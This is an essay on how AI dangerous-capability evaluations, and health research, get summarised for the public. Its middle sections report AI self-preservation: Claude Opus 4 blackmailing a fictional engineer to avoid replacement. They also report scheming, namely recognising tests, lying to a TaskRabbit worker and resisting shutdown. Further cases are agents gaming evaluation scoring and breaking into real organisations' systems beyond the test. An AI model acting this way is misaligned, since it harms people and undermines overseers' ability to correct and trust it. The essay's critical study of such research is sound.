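The way cheating is scored can change the estimate of when models will reach a danger threshold by more than a year. Suppose a hypothetical threshold is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and the doubling time is four months, roughly what METR has found since 2024. Starting from the 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, models would reach the threshold in about 15 months. Starting from 71 hours, they would reach it in less than five months, and at 270 hours the model has already passed it.

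METR has sometimes stated how far it expects a finding to carry over to later models. After testing GPT-5 in 2025, it judged that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated research or from models escaping control. A few months later, METR applied that judgement to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, after checking that OpenAI had made no changes that mattered for those risks. The newer model's estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. The earlier finding was still useful because METR had said which later models the finding covered.

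A more recent judgement may have held for only weeks. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold it had set, at which its AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) reports METR's findings after 11 weeks of access to internal data. METR found that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

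If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, just short of the threshold. But the range extends well above and below this, and Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Naam cites two economists who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning about the cause from the public report, so outsiders can't tell whether the company was wrong in August or was right then but out of date by October.

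METR's evidence included three internal models that were better than any available to the public. Zvi argues that progress could seem to have hardly accelerated if you looked only at the public models. Someone who tests only released models may therefore get a result that is accurate for those models but already out of date for the company's internal ones.

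## How have early results on dangerous AI capabilities been summarised for the public?

Summaries of an AI model's test results can cause false alarm or false reassurance, depending on which details they leave out. Nobody appears to have measured how often either happens with dangerous-capability evaluations, as Sumner and colleagues did with health research. But a few prominent cases make it possible to compare the original reports with the summaries and headlines that most people saw.

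### Beginners in a virus laboratory

Until recently, most evidence about AI and biological weapons came from written work, and headlines did not always make that clear. The study behind The Decoder's *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses* was a classroom exercise in designing a virus. In April 2025 TIME published Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The models had outscored virologists on written questions about laboratory problems but had done no laboratory work.

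In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether such knowledge helps people in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use only the internet. The rest could also use leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the automatic filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results. The table gives the success rates as rounded in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

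| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

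Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 86%.

### Reading the trial as danger

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* put the most impressive number in its headline and left out the 55% for people who had only the internet. The 14-percentage-point gap was not statistically significant in the full sample (P = 0.059). Writing that AI makes beginners "1.4 times better at building viruses" would be just as misleading, because the estimate is for a single task and its interval includes the possibility of no benefit.

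Active Site's own summary is mostly careful, but it emphasises that the AI group did better at "16 out of 17 steps". The paper gives 21 of 22. Either figure sounds more conclusive than it is, because the steps are not independent. If more people in one group start a task, more people in that group will probably also reach the second and third steps.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports the null result accurately, but well below the alarming headline. It quotes Joe Torres, one of the researchers, who said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But it also quotes Luca Righetti, another senior author, who said that people should not dismiss the fact that any novices managed to "synthesise a virus". That phrase goes further than the paper. The participants did the steps as separate exercises, some of them simplified,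 in a laboratory that others had equipped. Hong and colleagues write that the results do not show that anyone could carry out a complete project alone.

Smaller studies are even easier to overstate. Los Alamos National Laboratory had non-experts use AI to learn how to engineer bacteria that produce insulin, and announced that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". Hong and colleagues describe the earlier hands-on studies, including this one, as pilots with no more than ten participants. Such a study can show how people use a chatbot in the lab, but it is far too small to measure how much the chatbot helps.

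### Reading the trial as safety

The same trial can also appear to show that AI doesn't help people build weapons. Someone who reports only "no significant uplift" leaves out the width of the uncertainty interval, the participants' inexperience and the models' age. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A person with a biology degree might get more out of a model and be more likely to notice when it is wrong.

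The reason for the failures also matters, because a more knowledgeable chatbot might not help beginners much if what they lacked was manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found another explanation for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces of DNA. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method on their last attempt, and the success rate among them was 41%.

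The 41% may be too optimistic an estimate for the other participants, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But bad advice from the models seems to have held some people back, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Newer models are still only predicted to give greater uplift, and Active Site's planned follow-up trial could test that prediction. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) likewise warn biosecurity professionals against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience for protection.

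Righetti, then at METR, gave a more balanced reading on its website (2026). He wrote that several people had lowered their risk estimates somewhat because of the result, but that such trials might underestimate what people could do with a model outside a study. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong.

Forecasters also treated the trial as modest evidence. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity specialists and people with strong forecasting records. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. After seeing the trial's results, the 65 who answered again lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3%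 to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues conclude that AI was less useful than forecasters had expected, but this conclusion combines two predictions. The trial clearly contradicts the forecast that a quarter of beginners with AI would succeed, since the 95% interval for that group's success rate runs from about 1% to 13%. It does not rule out the forecast that AI would roughly double the success rate.

### Three takeovers in ten attempts

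In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had taken over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

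The institute explained the test's limits in the same post. Its staff had directed the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The network had no active defenders and lacked some common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

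News outlets resolved this uncertainty in opposite directions. The headline of Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* puts "unprecedented" in quotation marks, but the word does not appear in the institute's post. The article did mention that the environments were controlled. Help Net Security reported in *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". But the institute had not tested it on any, so it had no evidence that the model would fail.

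Tom Quinn correctly reported on the news site Digit that the institute had been unable to determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. However, the summary above his article says that the model struggled with "real‑world attack chains", although every attack in the test was simulated.

Coverage also confused different versions of the model. In May the institute reported that a newer version had completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities". But according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic had already given the stronger version to partner companies on 7 April, so the model those companies used had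 not improved in a month. The institute's first results apparently came from an earlier, weaker version and so understated what the companies already had.

The improvement on the first simulation may also be partly due to luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least as large as three successes against six would occur more than a third of the time (P = 0.37). The second simulation gives clearer evidence of what the newer version can do. Ten failures would have been weaker evidence, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row about one time in 18.

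### Blackmail in a fictional company

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a long technical report, on its new model Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails showing that the company was about to replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

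Anthropic explained that it had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The system card shows that the model could choose blackmail under extreme pressure, but gives no estimate of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

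The headlines left out much of this. TechCrunch's was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and the BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both use the general present tense, which often makes health findings sound broader than they are. Here it makes what happened in an invented story sound like a habit of the model. TechCrunch's wording could also suggest that real engineers had tried to shut the model down.

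A headline about Claude alone also makes blackmail sound unique to one company's model. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time. Anthropic wrote that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

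In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reported that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in the test. "Claude blackmails people" is therefore out of date as a description of the models' behaviour in this test. The change fits Bowman's argument that developers tend to remove the failures people point out.

But a score of zero does not show that Anthropic has eliminated the tendency, because the scenario became famous and newer models may recognise it as a test. In the 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. A zero could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

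### The chimpanzee comparison

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers themselves encourage such overreading. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, which later tested Mythos. They criticise research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

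A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. But they had not worked out how often she would produce a fitting combination by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

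Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In one well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test meant to block computer programs. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and browsed the web for the model, which could not do so itself.

Many studies also lack a comparison that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. Suppose a researcher tells a model to solve as many problems as possible and also to shut itself down. If it sometimes keeps working, it may be resisting shutdown, or it may be handling contradictory instructions inconsistently. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such tests with a harmless scenario. If the model is just as inconsistent when given contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend, its behaviour in the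 shutdown test is weak evidence that it wants to survive.

The critics make a similar objection to the blackmail study, because the researchers had removed the model's other ways of reaching its goal and put it under strong pressure. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one.

This criticism is persuasive about propensity, and more runs of the same scenario would not answer it. The comparison with an actor is less reassuring about harm because, unlike an actor on stage, a model with access to a real email account could send a real threat, whether or not it has anything like a motive.

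Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously. They answer the objection that researchers should accept weak evidence when catastrophe is at stake. Like Douglas, they hold that the importance of an outcome should not distort the assessment of the evidence. But they accept that models improve so quickly that an early, less rigorous report is sometimes justified.

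### When models entered real systems

A year after the critique, models being tested caused harm outside fictional scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI found that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly.

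These incidents are serious evidence against the view that a lack of rigorous studies meant there was nothing to worry about. They also weaken one of Summerfield and colleagues' answers to critics, that a capable model without a propensity to scheme is less dangerous because "you can tell them what to do". A model that follows instructions can still cause damage if people make a mistake in those instructions or in the boundaries of the test.

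The incidents don't show that the blackmail headlines were right, however. The agents were taking part in hacking tests, so they were meant to attack something, but they attacked the wrong targets. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. That is more like the cheating METR had already seen in GPT-5.6 Sol than like a model trying to survive.

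A headline calling the attack an "AI rebellion" would imply a motive for which there is no evidence, while "test error" would leave out that the models broke into real organisations' systems. The incidents also do not show how often models would succeed against well-defended networks, because a disclosed break-in gives no count of failed attempts.

### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules. In the 2025 version of those rules, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

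"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence, and it can become true either because a model did alarmingly well or because the tests became too easy to show where its abilities end. The second had already happened in biology. METR notes that companies used to help rule out danger partly by showing that their models scored worse than experts on biology tests, but could no longer do so once the models began to score better. By 2025, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. The beginners' trial later found no clear benefit, but that does not make the precautions a mistake.

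At least some headlines about Astra kept the uncertainty. Reuters wrote of a "possible critical cybersecurity risk" and Help Net Security of "potential critical cyber capabilities". On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level. An August report that Astra was at that level would have matched the later designation, but it would have gone beyond what OpenAI had said at the time.

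The September designation is also easy to misread, because it concerns the model's abilities and not its safeguards. OpenAI restricted the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the version it released to the public refuses advanced cyber requests. A headline such as "OpenAI releases critically dangerous AI" would leave out these safeguards, while "Astra refuses to hack" would leave out the chance that someone gets around them.

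Outsiders can't easily check either statement, because companies write their own thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety rules of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Large developers also have a legal reason to stay vague, because under a California law they can be fined up to $1 million for breaking their own published rules.

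### Who gains from a louder or quieter warning?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. It may gain a reputation for responsibility, and it can sell the same abilities to people who defend networks. But admitting to danger can also invite regulation, lawsuits and a delayed launch. Companies therefore have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down, and a motive alone does not show which a company has done.

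Anthropic claimed that Mythos was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws, which sceptics called hype. Epoch AI tested this by combining the results of about 15 public and private tests, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests were about exploiting known flaws, so the result supports the claim about exploiting flaws but leaves the claim about finding them largely untested.

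The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Recorded flaws at 21 organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos to look for them, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Some sceptics had compared a rival model with the weaker version of Mythos, so their criticism was valid for that version but not for the one in use.

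Companies' reassurances need the same checking. In April 2026, SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* relayed a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts described disturbing conversations with chatbots. One, Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said a chatbot had volunteered steps he had not thought to ask about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

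The conversations can't show uplift, because nobody compared them with what the same people could have found elsewhere. They also came from experts, who can recognise a good answer more easily than beginners can. The companies' answer is also inconclusive, because a model can help someone by selecting and organising public information, and the beginners' trial was too small to rule out such a benefit.

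Testers and critics have interests too. Summerfield and colleagues point out that most people who study AI scheming already worry about powerful AI and belong to a close-knit community, which makes it easier for them to see what they expect to see. A government institute or a non-profit may find it easier to raise money when its subject looks urgent. OpenAI also supplied the models for the Los Alamos study and worked with the laboratory on it.

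The beginners' trial shows one way to limit the influence of such interests. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work to prevent biological catastrophes. They advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered their main measure publicly before the participants started work. If they had switched their main result to the 69% success rate in growing cells after seeing the data, anyone could have noticed by checking the registration.

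## How can a report make clear how long an effect lasts?

Five words, "two days after the race", are enough to make clear when the marathon researchers found less myelin. Writers may leave out such details because they fear losing coverage, readers or trust. Perhaps no trial has tested statements of duration, but researchers have tested other caveats, mostly warnings that a study cannot prove cause and effect, and found that they usually do little to reduce coverage, readership or trust.

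### Do caveats get into the news?

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covers 996 press releases and 1,250 news stories about research from 2011. It combines press releases from eight leading journals with the team's earlier sample from British universities. Only 14% of the relevant releases had a caveat about cause and effect, and only 15% of those that gave explicit advice had a caveat about the advice.

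When a press release included a caveat about cause and effect, 46% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 10% when it did not. For caveats about advice, the figures were 47% and 8.5%. The odds ratios in the paper's results section, 7.6 for causal claims and 9.5 for advice, match these percentages, but the abstract gives 9.5 and 9.6.

Caveats did not seem to put journalists off. Of the releases with a causal caveat, 63% led to at least one news story, compared with 47% of those without. Releases with a caveat about advice led to news slightly less often than those without (48% against 56%), but that gap could easily be due to chance. These are correlations, so press officers may have written more carefully about the studies they expected to attract attention. Sumner and colleagues warn that if caveats became common, journalists might ignore them more often.

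### Adding caveats at random

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether caveats themselves make a difference by suggesting changes to real press releases. Nine British press offices sent them 312 drafts about health research, and they chose at random which changes to suggest for each. For some drafts, they suggested matching the main claim to the evidence, with "might increase" for an observational study and "increases" for an experiment. For others, they suggested adding a sentence about what the study could show, for example that it "does not allow us to conclude that drinking wine caused the increased cancer risk". Some drafts got both suggestions. The control drafts got an irrelevant suggestion, such as "drink" for "beverage".

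The groups in the trial differed much less than the researchers had planned, partly because press offices could refuse the proposed sentences. They accepted 66 of 111. Another 48 drafts already had such a sentence, so the trial added one to only 66 of the 159 drafts assigned to receive it (42%). It changed the wording of the main claims in even fewer, 35 of 144. Press officers had also become more cautious on their own. Explicit caveats appeared in under 10% of releases about observational studies in 2014 and 2015, but in over 30% of the drafts in the trial.

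An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not the press office accepted the suggestion. In this analysis, 15% of news stories included a statement about cause and effect when the researchers had tried to add one to the press release, compared with 10% when they had not, but the confidence interval is consistent with no effect. Headlines matched the evidence slightly more often when the researchers had suggested wording (56% compared with 52%), and that difference was statistically significant.

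An as-treated analysis instead compares press releases by what they contained when they went out. The difference is then much larger, with 20% of news stories including a statement about cause and effect if the release had one, and under 1% if it did not. This evidence is weaker because press officers decided which releases included the statement, so the groups were not random. Still, a journalist who repeats an unusual sentence from a press release probably got it there, although reporters covering the study of alcohol in pregnancy often added a similar caveat themselves.

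Press officers' choices are a bigger problem for the results on coverage. Releases that contained the statement made the news 66% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, but press officers may have been more willing to accept the statement for important studies. When releases are grouped by their random assignment, 53% of those meant to receive the statement made the news, compared with 56% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

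The trial changed only 42% of the relevant drafts, so these comparisons understate any benefit or harm. If rejected suggestions had no effect, dividing the differences by 0.42 gives a rough estimate for the releases that did change. By that estimate, adding a statement to a release made news stories about 12 percentage points more likely to include one and reduced coverage by about 7 points, though both figures are very uncertain. Adams and colleagues conclude that caveats are unlikely to harm news interest. The trial makes a large loss unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

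The press officers' new caution may not last, either. Fiscutean and Rosu used software to count expressions of scientific uncertainty in the media. General-interest outlets used more of them early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but had returned to their old level by the time the pandemic was declared over. Science-focused outlets kept using them.

### Do readers lose interest?

*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 164 people read nine short science stories, some of which ended with a caveat. Half rated how confident the researchers seemed, and half rated how interesting the story was, from 0 to 100. A caveat calling for more research lowered perceived confidence by about 14 points, and one that also gave a specific reason lowered it by about 19. Interest changed by less than half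 a point. In a later experiment, a more appealing topic raised interest by ten points, while a caveat again made almost no difference.

Caveats that made no sense still lowered perceived confidence by about six points. One story reported that testosterone made people worse at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and presented as a "caveat" that the hormone also increased activity in part of the brain, which does not limit the finding. Readers evidently become more cautious when they see a phrase such as "one limitation", even if they do not learn what to be cautious about. A writer who ends a story about runners' brains with "more research is needed" may therefore make readers doubt the whole study without telling them that the change was measured at 48 hours.

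The participants gave their ratings immediately after reading each story, so these experiments, like many exposure studies, cannot show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

Caveats did not detectably put off the trainee journalists who chose among press releases in the same project. Of the 323 reasons they gave for their decisions about releases with a caveat, only 17 concerned the caveat or the need for more research. But all 17 were reasons for rejecting a release, and they made up about one in eight of the reasons for rejection. With 29 students each judging 16 releases, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of a few percentage points in how often they chose releases with caveats.

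There is clearer evidence that uncertain wording reduces sharing on social media. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) analysed about 2.2 million tweets about research, using software to score how uncertain each one sounded. Tweets that were one standard deviation more uncertain than the same person's usual tweets got about 4% fewer retweets. In an experiment, 292 people were less willing to share uncertain messages than certain ones, and expected the uncertain ones to interest their followers less.

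The experiment, however, compared extreme wordings that few careful writers would use. In one pair of messages, a study either "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic "significantly enhances" the absorption of amino acids, or suggests that it "might potentially enhance" it. The phrase "two days after the race" gives a time rather than expressing doubt, so it may not discourage sharing in the same way.

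### Do readers lose trust?

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) showed people figures such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a range, and some read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly (d = −0.15), and the vague sentence lowered it more (d = −0.55). The range had almost no effect on trust in the source (d = −0.03), but the vague sentence reduced it a little (d = −0.21). Van der Bles and colleagues also added a range to the unemployment rate in a real article on the BBC News website. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the number or the statisticians among the 1,531 readers who answered their questions.

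Newer studies mostly agree that stating uncertainty does little to reduce trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people and found that giving a range may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in the source. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports two randomised trials, in which a margin of error made the information seem less trustworthy to Norwegians in one version of the text but had no significant effect in the United States.

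Participants in those trials who read about the uncertainty were also less likely to say they would wear glasses to protect themselves from COVID-19. That is a reasonable response to weak evidence, but it means someone who warns the public honestly may persuade fewer people to take precautions than someone who exaggerates.

Acknowledging uncertainty may help preserve trust when the evidence changes. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe an experiment in which people read a government representative's claims about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, then learned that it worked less well than claimed. Trust generally fell, but it fell less among people whose original message had mentioned uncertainty. If everyone recovers, a scientist who said that damage "might last" may likewise lose less trust than one who called it permanent.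 Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on what happens when people hear about uncertainty repeatedly.

These experiments were about the size of a number or the strength of evidence, not how long an effect lasts. If their results also apply to duration, writing "nobody tested them after the second day" should reduce trust less than writing "the long-term effects are uncertain". The first wording is also more useful to readers.

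### A reporting standard for AI tests

AI developers publish the results of dangerous-capability evaluations in model reports, also called system cards, but no common format ensures that these reports include the details needed to interpret the results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a format for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The table summarizes its checklist.

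| Part of the report | What developers should disclose |
|---|---|
| Threat | The danger the test concerns, the results that would confirm or rule out a worrying ability, and a sample question with the model's answer |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of questions, how testers wrote the grading rules, who or what did the grading, and whether graders agreed |
| Model and elicitation | The exact version, the safeguards that were on, and how testers drew out its best performance |
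| Results | Typical or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How people performed and who they were, or why a human comparison was not suitable and what replaced it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and notable disagreements |

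Readers can better judge how long a result will hold if the report gives the exact version tested, the conditions that would prove the conclusion wrong, and the predictions. The checklist omits the date of the test and when the developer will repeat it, and both would be worth adding.

STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could meet the standard by disclosing everything about a test that was far too easy. The first version scores only the reporting of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, though it offers preliminary guidance on experiments with people, such as the trial with beginners in a virus laboratory. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly simple to extend to cybersecurity. Developers may leave out details that could help an attacker, but they should give those details to an independent body and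 publish a statement from it.

Outsiders can use STREAM to score model reports. The graded report in the paper's opening figure is a stylised example, so it does not show how well real companies do, but McCaslin and colleagues write that model reports frequently omit basic details of method. They illustrate why such details matter with OpenAI's report on o3, for which the company changed a published test of laboratory knowledge from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who did not know about it might compare the score with results from the original version.

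### Rewriting a claim about ecstasy

Most early studies of an exposure have no follow-up to report, and the brain scans of ecstasy users in 1998 are a good example. The Times of London told readers that scientists had hard evidence that ecstasy "destroys brain cells". A news story could have begun like this instead:

> **Heavy ecstasy users' brains looked different at least three weeks after their last dose**
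>
> Researchers scanned 14 people who had taken ecstasy 228 times on average, usually almost four tablets in a day. The scans suggested the users had less of a protein that recycles serotonin, a brain chemical, than 15 people who had never taken the drug. The users said they had taken no drugs for at least three weeks. Nobody scanned the users before they first took ecstasy or again later, so the study cannot show whether the drug caused the difference or whether it will fade. It also cannot show whether nerve endings had died or living cells were making less of the protein.

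The new version is longer than the old claim, but its headline contains the two most important limits, heavy use and the time since the last dose. An editor who cuts the story from the bottom will remove the explanation of the protein before either limit. Changing the original claim to "Ecstasy may destroy brain cells" would have made it more cautious, but someone who has taken two tablets still could not tell that the people in the study had taken hundreds.

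When researchers do have a follow-up, its result belongs in the same sentence as the effect. For the marathon study, that sentence could read, "Scans of ten runners showed signs of less myelin two days after a marathon, but the six scanned again at two months had recovered on average." The number six matters because "the runners recovered" would suggest that the researchers had checked all ten.

### Rewriting a claim about an AI model

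A reassuring claim about an AI model needs the same treatment. Suppose that a company announces: "Our model cannot break into well-defended networks." The details in this corrected version are invented:

In June 2026, testers had the 12 May version of Model K try 20 times to break into a simulated company network with active defenders. They switched off its safeguards and allowed four hours per attempt. The model failed every time, as the developer's previous model had, while five of eight security professionals succeeded. Twenty failures do not rule out a success rate of about one in seven. More time, better tools or a newer version of the model could change the result.

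If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded in one attempt in seven would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. The comparison with professionals shows that the task was possible in the time allowed. If nobody had succeeded, the test might have been too hard to distinguish a weak model from a dangerous one. If the safeguards had been on, the testers would also have needed to report how often the model refused to try.

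The same details would have prevented several mistakes in the coverage of Claude Mythos Preview. Reporters who named the version tested and mentioned that the simulated network had no active defenders would not have needed to correct their stories when a newer version did better the next month.
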